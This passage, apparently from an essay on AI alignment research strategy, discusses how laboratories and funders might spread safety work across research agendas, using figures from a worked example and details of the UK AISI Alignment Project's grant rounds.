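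Some duplication between laboratories is also necessary, because each has to monitor its own systems. But if laboratories publish what they learn, they gain much less from all exploring the same new idea. Two laboratories could test different training methods and then both adopt the better one. Publishing failures would also help other groups avoid repeating them.

Pressure to release products pulls laboratories towards the same few agendas. A method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably also makes the chatbot easier to sell, so the method will attract staff even if nobody has judged it the best protection against a misaligned superintelligence. Leaders may also have less control over what researchers work on than they appear to. The review quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on".

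A laboratory can also enlarge its safety effort. If 3% of a company's 5,000 staff work on safety, moving another 1% across adds 50 people, an increase of a third. The benefit depends heavily on which agendas they work on. In the worked example, doubling the field to 24 teams raises the chance of success from 0.380 to only 0.399 if all the teams work on A, but to 0.557 if they are divided between both agendas.

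A laboratory could check whether it is concentrating for good reasons by listing its safety projects and crossing out everything it would do anyway to sell its next model. If most of the remaining work belongs to one agenda, the laboratory's leaders should be able to name the access or expertise that makes it especially suited to that work. If their main reason is that competitors do the same, they should move some people to other agendas, unless the work is needed to protect systems already in use.

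### A funder with several lines to back

A funder can back several agendas at once, and it sees proposals that nobody else has compared. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. With 60 grants in the first round, about 40 shortlisted projects missed out. The best of those in each agenda would be a good guide to what the next £500,000 could do there, which a funder can't tell just from knowing which agenda is most promising overall.

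What a grant achieves also depends on other funders. Suppose a donor gives £1 million to a project on A that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded. A gets no more money than it would have had anyway, and the donor has in effect paid for whatever Coefficient Giving does with the £1 million it saves. That may still be a good use of the money. Funders can avoid this by telling one another what they plan to support and what they have turned down.

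A funder can start several lines of research with small grants and expand the ones that do well, but new calls for proposals are slow. The government announced the Alignment Project in July 2025 and the first grants on 20 February 2026, about seven months later. If a similar call had opened in November 2026, the first money would have arrived in about June 2027, just when a training method would have to be finished in the early-deadline example. For that deadline, a funder should top up grants to teams already working. New calls are more useful for later deadlines, which fits Forethought's advice that funders lean towards 2035.

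Funders who plan to expand work later should also make sure that the money to do so will still be available. The Alignment Project had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but later said a similar programme that year was unlikely. A small donor who had started a promising line of work and was counting on the fund to expand it would have had to find another way to do so.

A funder can test its motives by noticing how it reacts when another funder gives a large grant to its favourite agenda. Normally the grant should make it less eager to give more, because the agenda's most useful work is now more likely to happen without its money. It has reason to be more eager if the agenda needs a minimum size and is now close to reaching it, or if the other funder has seen results that it hasn't seen itself. If neither is true and the grant still makes the agenda look more attractive, the funder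 is probably copying.
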